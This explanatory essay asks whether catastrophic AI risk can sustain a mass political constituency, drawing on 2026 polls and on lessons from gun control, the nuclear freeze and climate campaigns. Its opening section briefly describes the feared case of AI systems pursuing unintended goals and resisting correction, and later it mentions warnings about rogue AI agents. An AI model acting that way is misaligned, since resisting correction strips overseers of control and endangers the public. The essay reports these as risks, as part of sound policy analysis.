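# Whether AI Risk Can Sustain a Mass Political Constituency

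## What would count as a mass constituency for AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about it mostly fear that someone could use a powerful system to do enormous damage, for instance by designing a weapon, or that a system could pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. They want governments to act because they do not expect companies to hold back on their own. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to rivals that do not, while everyone shares the danger. Their requests range from modest rules, such as making developers disclose more and protecting employees who report problems, to a halt in the development of the most powerful systems.

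For years, AI risk was a cause of specialists. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts how its advocates took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks and tried to persuade from the inside. Some of them now want the support of ordinary citizens, as environmental campaigners have. Many people already tell pollsters that AI worries them, but whether they count as a mass constituency depends on what sort of public support moves politicians.

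### Constituencies and their lookalikes

A constituency usually means the district a legislator represents. Local News Matters' *Why gun control laws don't pass Congress* (2022) distinguishes this geographic constituency from the electoral one, the people who voted for the legislator. The two can want different things. Only 24% of Americans who voted for a Republican House member in 2020 wanted to make it harder to buy a gun, and a member who hopes for re-election has a strong reason to listen to those voters first.

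A mass constituency is a large, lasting and visible body of people who reward or punish politicians over an issue. Nobody has a defensible number for "large". In *Disarmed*, a study of why gun control never became a popular movement in the United States, Goss (2006) declines to set a threshold, arguing that any figure would be arbitrary. Goss instead looks at how many people take part, what kinds of people they are, how intensely they participate, and for how long.

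A poll majority is easily mistaken for a constituency. The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason for caution in 1964, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions several times over four years. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in two successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. Answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, fitted almost perfectly a model in which some respondents never changed their views and the rest answered at random. Many people, then, had no opinion until an interviewer asked for one. Answers were also less stable on subjects more remote from daily life, so answers to poll questions about human extinction may be especially unstable.

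Converse called the people with real opinions on a question its issue public, meaning the minority of citizens who care about one issue enough to follow it and act on it. None of the eight issue publics he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than a fifth. They overlapped only loosely, so a person who followed race policy might ignore foreign aid. Letters to editors and changed votes come from these groups. Still, an issue public may be scattered, unorganised and invisible to the people its members want to influence. It may also contain few issue voters, meaning people whose vote would change because of a candidate's position on that issue.

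Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others, as distinct from their opinion on it. A voter can be convinced that AI threatens humanity and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned Americans to one of three questionnaires: ordinary agree-or-disagree scales; the same scales with a follow-up on how important the issue was to the respondent; or a fixed budget for buying votes for and against various policies, with each additional vote on a policy using more of the budget than the last. The importance question and the budget were both better than the agreement scales alone at identifying people who cared enough to act on their opinions. But salience can rise in a week of bad news and then fall, and a constituency has to last after it falls.

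Politicians also have good reason to take notice of a well-funded group, even if it has no members. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million, Transformer reports. It is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It aims to help politicians who favour its pro-AI agenda and oppose those who do not. It does not need members to do this, and an equally rich fund on the side of caution would not need them either.

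### How politicians recognise a constituency

Legislators cannot directly observe what voters think, so they rely on visible signs. In *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, the historical sociologist Tilly (2004) names four qualities that movements display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober behaviour and the presence of clergy or mothers with children convey worthiness. Matching badges and shared chants convey unity. Signatures and full streets convey numbers, and turning out in bad weather or making a visible sacrifice conveys commitment. In his account, these displays make a social movement only when they are part of a sustained campaign that extends beyond any one march or petition.

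In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested the four signs on 269 Belgian politicians. They showed them different versions of a television news item about a demonstration for a more humane asylum procedure. According to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*, about 500 people marched in one version and more than 5,000 in another, and the banners carried either a single message or various grievances. Numbers and unity had the most influence on how important the politicians thought the issue was, where they stood on it and what they intended to do. Worthiness affected only their position, and commitment affected only how important they thought the issue was. The politicians' existing convictions strongly influenced their responses throughout.

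Officials' intentions after watching a news clip may not translate into legislative votes. Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, studied votes from three US Congresses of the 1990s and found that legislators were more likely to support the preferences of people who protested than of people who did not. The advantage was greater for poor, minority and grassroots groups than for better-resourced ones. Gause argues that protesting is harder for groups with fewer resources, so their protests reveal more about how much an issue matters to them. The evidence covers civil rights and related causes, where protesters had a clear interest of their own, and it may apply less well to a danger that everyone shares.

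A crowd matters mainly for what it suggests about people who stayed at home. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that politicians respond to 5,000 activists because they are betting that many more people share the activists' views, not because they want those 5,000 votes. If politicians come to suspect that funders assembled the crowd, the bet looks worse.

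### Five tests

Five tests can tell a constituency from a mood.

1. Agreement: people accept that the danger is real and want the government to act.
2. Priority: they rank it high when they must choose between it and the economy, health care or immigration.
3. Costly action: they give up time or money for it, by joining, donating, writing to officials or marching.
4. Votes: some of them change their vote over it, in numbers that candidates notice.
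5. Persistence: they are still doing these things after the news has moved on.

A cause can have intense, organised supporters without wide agreement, or the reverse. In American gun politics, the gun owners who resist new restrictions are a minority, but their views are intense and organised. Universal background checks, which would extend the existing check on people who buy from licensed dealers to private sales, have wide agreement but less intense and organised support.

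Supporters of background checks for gun purchases easily outnumber opponents. Stanford Public Pulse's *Background Checks and Waiting Periods* gathers national surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which between 79% and 92% of respondents backed universal checks. In gun-friendly Arizona, support was 81% in March 2026, according to OH Predictive Insights' *81% of Arizona Voters Support Universal Background Checks for Gun Purchases* (2026).

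But gun control tends to rank low among voters' priorities. The Trace (2022), a news outlet that covers gun violence, cites a May 2022 Monmouth University poll in which people ranked gun control near the bottom of six policy areas by importance to their vote. The pollster Ashley Koning told KANW (2024) that Americans usually do not mention gun safety when they name the problems that matter most to their vote.

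Supporters and opponents of gun laws differ most clearly in how much they act on their views. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, asked a national sample about requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Opponents were much more likely to have written a letter or given money, even though supporters felt slightly more strongly, contrary to the usual assumption. A 2011 repeat of the survey, described in Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox*, found the same pattern. In that survey, 57% favoured permits and 43% did not, and supporters again reported stronger feelings, but 13% of opponents had both given money and written to an official, against 3% of supporters. Opponents who had done both therefore outnumbered supporters who had done both by more than three to one.

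Other measures show a narrower gap. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, Oliphant and Gramlich found that 22% of people who wanted looser gun laws had at some time contacted an official about them, compared with 15% of those who wanted stricter ones. The gap in group membership is wider. Goss estimates that all the national and state gun control groups together had at most 268,000 members in the early 2000s, while the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, had about four million. NRA membership explains only part of the difference, since just one gun owner in five belongs to it. A researcher quoted in KU News' *Gun owners are more politically active, study finds* (2018) points to identity, since someone who owns a gun as a constitutional right, rather than for hunting, has linked gun ownership to politics from the start.

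In surveys, gun owners stand out less as single-issue voters than their reputation suggests. Gallup (2017) found that 30% of gun-owning voters would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on gun control, but so would 20% of voters without guns, who are the larger group. In PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted* (2024), 41% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said the same. The two sides of gun politics are far less evenly matched than these answers imply, so the answers are not a reliable guide, since people can call themselves issue voters in a survey without voting that way.

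Ballot results are stronger evidence than polls. Four Democratic-leaning states voted on background checks for guns or ammunition between 2014 and 2016, and support fell between 22 and 36 points short of what national polls implied, according to The Trace. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* reported that Maine's measure lost by 52% to 48%. The results closely followed each state's partisan split in the 2016 presidential election. Much of the near-unanimous support found in polls disappeared once opponents campaigned.

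On persistence, Goss describes how notorious shootings repeatedly led to outrage and a flurry of calls and donations, then quiet. Meanwhile, gun rights groups worked state by state on bills to loosen concealed-carry rules and stop cities from passing their own gun laws.

Supporters of background checks have had some influence. After the massacres in Buffalo and Uvalde in 2022, fifteen Republican senators helped pass a federal gun law, though McDermott and Jones (2022) judge that it fell far short of what large majorities wanted. The Rockefeller Institute's *Understanding the New Gun Policy Collision* (2022) mentions pressure from constituents to "do something", hopes of pleasing swing voters in the midterms, and a poll showing that gun-owning households approved of the bill. A weak constituency also doesn't explain every defeat. In 2013, a bill to expand background checks won 54 votes in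 the Senate but failed because the chamber's rules required 60.

Goss also doubts that the quiet majority is merely apathetic. Its members may have lacked good opportunities to show how much they cared, partly because gun control advocates made less use of state and local politics than their opponents did. If so, the absence of a constituency at one moment is weak evidence that nobody could build one.

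### Why it matters whether one exists

Suppose a senator privately believes that advanced AI could kill a great many people. A bill to reduce that risk uses up staff time and favours, may bring a hostile super PAC into the next primary, and guards against something that has not happened. If no voter will reward the senator for acting or punish inaction, the senator can hold that belief and still do nothing. Goss argues that organised citizens change this by giving politicians reliable information about what constituents want and political cover for a difficult vote.

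Legislation does not always need popular movements. American states had about 275 gun control laws by the start of 2000, and nearly 40% of them dated from before 1970, when supporters had barely begun to organise. Elected officials had generally acted on their own initiative, and most of the measures were modest. Goss expects popular movements to make the most difference where a proposal has broad support but faces well-organised opponents, and AI regulation is now in roughly that position.

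Those who want limits on AI disagree about whether to seek a mass constituency. Campaigners such as PauseAI US, which wants to pause development of the most powerful systems, believe the public already agrees with them and needs to be organized to act. They do not trust the industry, or advocates working quietly inside it, to slow the race without public pressure. Leicht and others believe a popular movement would drift towards other grievances, become fixed on outdated demands and damage the credibility of experts. They would rather rely on those experts, supported by narrower groups with their own concerns, such as artists or workers.

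## Why distant catastrophes are hard to organise around, and when they have been

Social scientists had reasons to doubt that people would organise against a distant catastrophe long before AI risk became a political subject. Put together, the reasons make this argument:

1. Everyone enjoys a safer world whether or not they helped to bring it about, so most people leave the work to others.
2. Safety rules cost a few companies a great deal and help each citizen only a little, so the companies fight harder.
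3. Voters reward politicians for help after a disaster but not for work that prevents one.
4. A disaster that never happened leaves nothing to point to, so success wins no supporters.
5. Public attention to a problem rises and then falls, whether or not anyone has solved it.
6. Therefore no mass constituency will form around a distant catastrophe, or if one forms it will not last.

The campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change count against this conclusion, since both drew enormous crowds. But the premises are worth considering first, because they explain much of what happened to those crowds afterwards.

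### Leaving it to others

The economist Mancur Olson set out the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A free rider enjoys a benefit that other people provided. Olson argued that people may fail to act together even when they all want the same thing and know it.

Suppose a million people want a law that would make AI safer, and the law would be worth $2,000 to each of them. A campaign asks each for $50. If everyone gives, the $50 million raises the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and smaller sums raise it in proportion. Each person would then get an expected benefit of $200 (ten per cent of $2,000) for $50. But one person's $50 raises the chance by only one in ten million, which is worth a fiftieth of a cent to that person. Each of the million people therefore does better to keep the money and hope the others pay.

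Olson concluded that large groups organise only when people are forced to contribute, as with compulsory union membership, or when contributors get something that others cannot, such as cheap insurance through a farmers' association. Small groups organise more easily because each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

The calculation changes if donors care about anyone else. A single $50 gift brings the million people a combined gain of $200, so a donor who values strangers' benefits a quarter as much as their own would break even. If the law were worth as much to each of 300 million people, valuing strangers' benefits 1/1,200 as much would be enough. The more people are in danger, the less altruism a donor needs for the gift to be worthwhile, and catastrophic AI risk endangers everybody. Olson acknowledged that his theory suited economic interest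 groups better than philanthropic ones. But an altruist still has to believe that the gift will make a difference, and many people do not believe that their own efforts do.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on many people or few. Safety regulation typically helps many people slightly and hurts one industry badly, so the industry has a strong reason to organise and the people who benefit have little. AI developers fit this description. They are few and rich, and some of their backers already finance super PACs.

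Wilson thought the industry could lose. He called this pattern entrepreneurial politics because a skilled advocate can use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this to American carmakers in the 1960s, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. The example weakens the claim that politicians can safely ignore a diffuse danger, but Nader had no mass membership at the time, so it does not show that a mass constituency will form around one.

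### Why prevention goes unrewarded

Voters' response to disaster spending is the best-measured part of the argument. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal spending in some 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, to test whether the president's party did better than usual where the government had spent more than usual. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, went with no detectable gain.

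Spending on disaster preparedness was much better value than spending on relief. Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage in the last three cycles averaged $47 billion, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending avoided about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Counting later cycles, and allowing for interest and wear on the levees, raised the figure to about $15. These are averages, and the next project might save less. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

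Impatience does not explain voters' behaviour very well, because they ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also ignored collective relief, such as grants to clear debris. Only direct payments to individuals won votes.

That last result complicates the claim that prevention fails politically because it is invisible. Healy and Malhotra list invisibility among the possible explanations, since nobody can observe what a storm would have done without the levee. But anyone can see a cleared street, and clearing streets won the president's party no votes either. Perhaps voters prefer a cheque to a public good. If so, prevention is held back more by being shared than by being invisible, and protection from an AI catastrophe is about as widely shared as a benefit can be. Campaigners can make prevention more visible by counting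 warheads dismantled or coal plants closed, though they cannot show people a war or flood that didn't happen.

Voters may not be as indifferent to preparedness as the county results suggest. Excluding grants to firefighters, preparedness spending was under $2 per person in the three years before each election, and people may not have noticed it, though Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects did no better with voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate the demand for preparedness and could win votes by meeting it. The politics of background checks suggests that these findings could both be right.

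Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research finding that opposition comes from a lack of information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. This suggests that giving people facts is more likely to persuade them than a small disaster would be.

### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of fading public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, few people notice a problem. Then the public discovers it, becomes alarmed, and is very confident that somebody can fix it. Next, people realise what fixing it would cost. Their interest declines, and the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

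Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the busiest periods came during or just after the peak of public concern. But in five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing showed no such rise, and counts of reorganisations don't measure whether problems were solved. Still, an agency has staff and a budget, and it does not close when the public loses interest. A short burst of attention can therefore have lasting effects if it produces a law or an institution.

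Downs expected pollution to hold public attention longer than most problems, partly because people could see it, it threatened almost everyone, and they could blame a small group of rich and powerful culprits. He was roughly right. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows recalled that the publicity lasted almost a decade after the first Earth Day in 1970. Catastrophic AI risk also threatens everyone and has rich, recognisable companies to blame, but it has nothing as visible as a dirty river.

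### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, urged peace groups to unite in demanding that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the groups had already been promoting a moratorium for the United States alone. Forsberg told them that the great majority of Americans would agree if they made the moratorium mutual.

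Within three years the campaign had become one of the largest in American history. Nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and more than 2.3 million signed petitions. That year, about a third of the American electorate could vote on freeze measures, which were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. The freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Wisconsin voted first, in September, and approved its measure with 76% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. In New Jersey, 1.25 million people voted yes and 644,000 voted no, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. Polls in 1982 and 1983 put national support at about 72%, so the results were close to the polling, unlike in the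 votes on background checks. This may be partly because most of the freeze measures were advisory and imposed no burden on voters.

Far fewer people treated the freeze as a priority. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) compiled 69 surveys in which Americans named the country's main concern. In December 1983, 18% named something to do with nuclear war, compared with 52% who named the economy. The nuclear share was unusually high that month and averaged 9% over the year. Economic worries ranked higher in every year from 1982 to 1994. Yet in another poll in December 1983, 60% said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. But when a 1981 survey offered the option of being concerned and trying not to think about it, 47% chose it.

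*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that, in response to the threat, "most people do nothing." Residents of Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and respondents in Chicago put it at one in two. Most Americans expected to die in such a war, yet most never wrote to an official, joined a group or signed a petition. Activists' opinions were only a little stronger than everyone else's, but unlike most people, they thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens acting together could prevent it.

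This is consistent with the size of the crowd in New York. A million people was less than half of one per cent of the population, and about one American in a hundred signed the petitions. The freeze had a large issue public within a much larger body of passive supporters, which was enough for the White House to take notice.

President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, ran an interdepartmental group to counter the freeze campaign. He later told Wittner that the administration had seen the campaign as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and perhaps to the president's re-election. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan carried 49 states, including every state that had voted for a freeze two years earlier. The bloc of issue voters that officials had feared either did not exist or was too small to change the result.

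The peak was also short, lasting from the spring of 1982, when 159 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, to the end of 1983. Media coverage then fell quickly, and by the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view. What remained merged with an older group in 1987 to form Peace Action, which kept campaigning with far less attention.

The campaign's effect on policy is debatable. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated one, and the two governments never negotiated the freeze itself. Wittner nevertheless argues that the movement had a large effect. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced their freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. In late 1983 he told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.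 By the early 1990s the two powers had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals.

The obvious rival explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted disarmament. Wittner replies that Western peace campaigners had influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him acknowledging it. But the big agreements came after the American movement had faded, and they probably would not have happened without a willing Soviet leader. The movement's clearest effect was on Reagan, who seems to have become more willing to negotiate because of it.

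Fear of nuclear war has since returned to roughly its 1982 level, but without a movement like the one that brought out a million marchers that year. On Powell's average, about 40% of Americans in 1982 expected a nuclear war or called one inevitable. In a much more recent YouGov poll, 46% thought their country was likely to get into one within ten years. The questions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

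### Climate change

Climate change is a better test of persistence, because its campaigners have kept going for decades against a danger that builds slowly. Some 20 million Americans attended rallies for a cleaner environment on Earth Day in 1970, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Politics of the Environment, 1970-1987* (1987). They were worried about dirty air and water, but the organisations that grew out of that period later took up the climate, which gave its campaigners an advantage from the start.

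The largest climate protests came in September 2019, when organisers counted more than seven million participants worldwide in a week of strikes and marches. That wave had begun with Greta Thunberg's school strike in August 2018 and lasted about a year and a half, until the pandemic halted mass protests. Its peak was no longer than that of the nuclear freeze movement. Unlike the freeze, however, it followed earlier waves of protest, and organisations had survived between them.

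Voters have rarely put the environment first. In January 1996 Americans ranked it fourteenth among fifteen national problems, according to Resources for the Future, a research institute. When pollsters ask for the most important problem facing the country today, hardly anyone says global warming. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found more concern when the question was worded differently. The usual wording may understate concern about slow dangers, including AI risk, because "today" invites people to name problems they already feel. An earlier review by Resources for the Future found that support for environmental protection held up even after pollution had largely vanished from lists of the biggest problems.

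Ballot results have depended on what voters would have to pay. Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 with 59% against, and a carbon fee in 2018 with 57% against. Its legislature then passed a law that makes large polluters buy permits, and the proceeds go to things like public transport. When opponents tried to repeal that law in 2024, 62% of voters voted to keep it. Climate measures evidently do better with voters once they are in place and people have begun to benefit from them, much as Peters and Hogwood's evidence on agencies would suggest.

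Green parties are the strongest evidence that some people will vote on such an issue for a long time. Germany's Greens first entered the national parliament in 1983, won 14.8% of the vote in 2021 and joined the government. Not all of those voters were motivated by climate change, and the party also grew out of opposition to nuclear power. Proportional representation helped too, because a party supported by one voter in seven still wins seats. In American elections, where the leading candidate in each district takes the seat, the same share of voters, spread across the country, would elect almost nobody and would have to work through one of the two main parties.

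Some policy did follow the climate protests. Britain wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law in June 2019, at the height of the protests, and the United States passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. No Republican in Congress voted for the act, a sign of how partisan the issue had become, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its subsidies. The protests were only one of several causes of these policies, since wind and solar power had also become much cheaper. Global emissions were still rising in 2024.

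In both cases people organised against a distant catastrophe, but neither movement produced a majority that put the danger first, and their peaks lasted less than two years. Climate campaigners persisted better because they had lasting organisations, and in some countries a party, that kept working through the quiet periods.

### What AI risk has and lacks

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could show people photographs of Hiroshima. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think this is why the threat of nuclear war could move the public in 1983, while the threat from AI has not. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. Most people have seen an AI catastrophe only in films, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots make the danger seem like fiction.

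Images may have less effect than is sometimes claimed. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States that 100 million people watched in November 1983, has been credited with mobilising the public. The studies that Fiske reviewed found that it made people think more about nuclear war for a few weeks but did not change their views on policy. The share who worried "a lot" was 59% in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after the film. The film did affect President Reagan, who wrote in his diary, as Powell notes, that it had left him "greatly depressed".

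AI risk has some psychological advantages over climate change as a cause to organise around. A Wilson Center report on slow threats describes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's argument that people respond best to dangers that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. A nuclear attack is all four, whereas climate change is a gradual by-product of ordinary life. Named companies are building advanced AI deliberately, and some forecasters expect dangerous systems within a few years. That makes AI easier to be angry about, at least for people who believe the forecasts.

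Campaigners on AI could also make a simple demand. People could understand the call for a nuclear "freeze" without understanding missiles, and much the same is true of a "pause" on AI. But the freeze concerned two governments that had roughly equal arsenals and could watch each other's missile sites from space. A pause would have to hold for companies in several countries, whose computing is harder to inspect. The people who worry about AI also want different things. Cathy Rogers, a researcher on social movements, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its quarrelling factions agree on slowing and reversing global heating, and doubted whether the groups concerned about AI could settle on a single aim like that.

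The greatest difference is in the organisations that already existed. Hundreds of national bodies endorsed the nuclear freeze, including nearly all the major churches, the American Nurses Association and 25 national unions. Many had never taken a position on defence before. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* mentions that the Catholic Church added a pastoral letter in 1983. More than 370 city councils also endorsed the freeze, and by mid-1982 the campaign had a presence in three-quarters of congressional districts.

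These bodies did much to solve Olson's problem. They had already recruited members for other reasons, by offering worship, company or better wages, and had already paid for meeting halls and newsletters. Members could often support the freeze just by voting for it at a meeting they were attending anyway. Climate campaigners had a similar base in the existing conservation and anti-pollution groups.

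Catastrophic AI risk has no such base. Some organised groups do care about AI, such as screenwriters who have gone on strike over it and residents who oppose data centres near their homes, but according to Transformer there is little cohesion between them and the people who write about superintelligence. An alliance would give AI risk the members it lacks, but they would have their own priorities. A union that joined over jobs might well leave once it had won on jobs.

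## How many people are worried, and how many put AI first

In 2026 polls, most Americans said they were worried about AI and that the government should regulate it more strictly, but hardly any named it as the country's biggest problem. The size of this gap depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### What most people agree on

The most detailed American evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June. Many of its questions made people choose between two policies. In one, 78% chose mandatory safety standards for the most advanced systems and 8% chose no regulation. In another, 65% chose required government review of the most capable models and 22% chose voluntary review.

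The institute's headline figure came from a different kind of question, in which people agreed or disagreed with a statement. On these questions, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is dealt with.

The institute favours regulation, but pollsters without that aim have found similar majorities. In late September, 86% of the 1,202 adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most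 U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, as Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported.

Support falls as the proposed restriction gets harsher. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The firm defined this as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

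British opinion is similar. For *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025, oversampling ethnic minorities and closely fought constituencies. The effective sample after weighting was 2,774. In the survey, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited, while 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Yet 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. That distrust may discourage people from acting more than any lack of worry does, since the activists who opposed nuclear weapons in the 1980s stood out partly because they believed that acting together could work.

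### Catastrophe, jobs and children

People may want AI regulation because they fear extinction or because they fear for their wages. The Reuters/Ipsos poll offers the cleanest comparison because the same voters were asked about both fears. 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

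Quinnipiac's figure for catastrophe is higher, at 73%, but the question was whether future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival, which sets a low bar. Only 38% were very concerned, and the other 35% were somewhat concerned. In another Quinnipiac question, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Catastrophic AI risk covers both, but loss of control, which concerns many specialists, is the less common fear.

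*UK Compass* separates how much people fear an outcome from how likely they think it is. Britons both feared and expected the loss of privacy and of low-paid jobs. They also feared AI-assisted biological weapons, a loss of control over nuclear weapons, and threats to children's safety, but thought these less likely. They worried most intensely about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), with 51% extremely concerned.

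Even job loss is largely a worry about other people. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. That is up seven points from a year earlier, but it is only about a third of the share of voters who see a threat to workers in general. Near-term harms, which people already see or expect soon, do not automatically give them the personal stake that a distant catastrophe lacks.

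Other polls group different worries together. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that safety and security was the most common concern, chosen by 44% of Americans as one of their top two, compared with 35% each for the economy and society. But the safety and security option combined cyberattacks and scams with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% counts people worried about phone scams together with people worried about extinction.

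Voters may not separate their worries so clearly either. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns in the 2026 midterms. In his account, voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

### How few put AI first

Pollsters used several kinds of questions in 2026 to measure how much priority people gave AI, and AI did worse on the more demanding ones. AP-NORC asked adults before the 3 November midterms (reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked after the election, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the result at the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covered. The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Gallup (2026) let people answer in their own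 words.

| Poll | When and who | What people had to do | Share for AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |
| Navigator Research | Early October, about 1,000 registered voters | Pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on | 21% | Inflation and the cost of living, 61% |
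| Cygnal, in Mills | After the election, sample size not given | Say what drove their vote, from a list | 1% | Not given |
| The Economist/YouGov | 10–12 October, 1,403 registered voters | Name the most important problem in their own words | No AI category; "other", 2% | Inflation, 22% |
| Gallup | 1–19 July, 1,200 adults | Name the most important problem in their own words | Under 0.5% for technology | Government and poor leadership, 28% |

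Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest, the advancement of computers and technology, stayed below 0.5% (six people in a sample of 1,200) in every month from January to July except April, when it reached 1%. The Economist/YouGov poll came after September's warnings about rogue AI agents, but it had no category for AI either.

On Navigator's list, by contrast, AI has climbed quickly. The share of people who put it in their top five rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes. AI is gaining ground among people's secondary concerns, but few people put it first.

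Navigator's larger survey of 3,000 midterm voters fits Cygnal's result. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that the cost of living was the top motivation, and also singles out health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran, but not AI. Yet those same voters sided with the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin, according to Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026). Cygnal's respondents also wanted action on AI. When asked which industries the victorious Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

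None of these priority questions separates catastrophe from other worries about AI. Some of AP-NORC's 35% may have been thinking of AI's effect on their electricity bills, for example. The share of people who put catastrophic AI risk first can't be larger than the share who put AI first, and it is probably much smaller.

### How the questions shape the answers

A list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of, and a generous limit lets them choose several. EconoTimes gives AP-NORC's figures for the economy, the cost of living, health care, Iran and AI, which add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three of these five among the most important issues. People can call AI important in such a poll without ranking it above any of the other issues.

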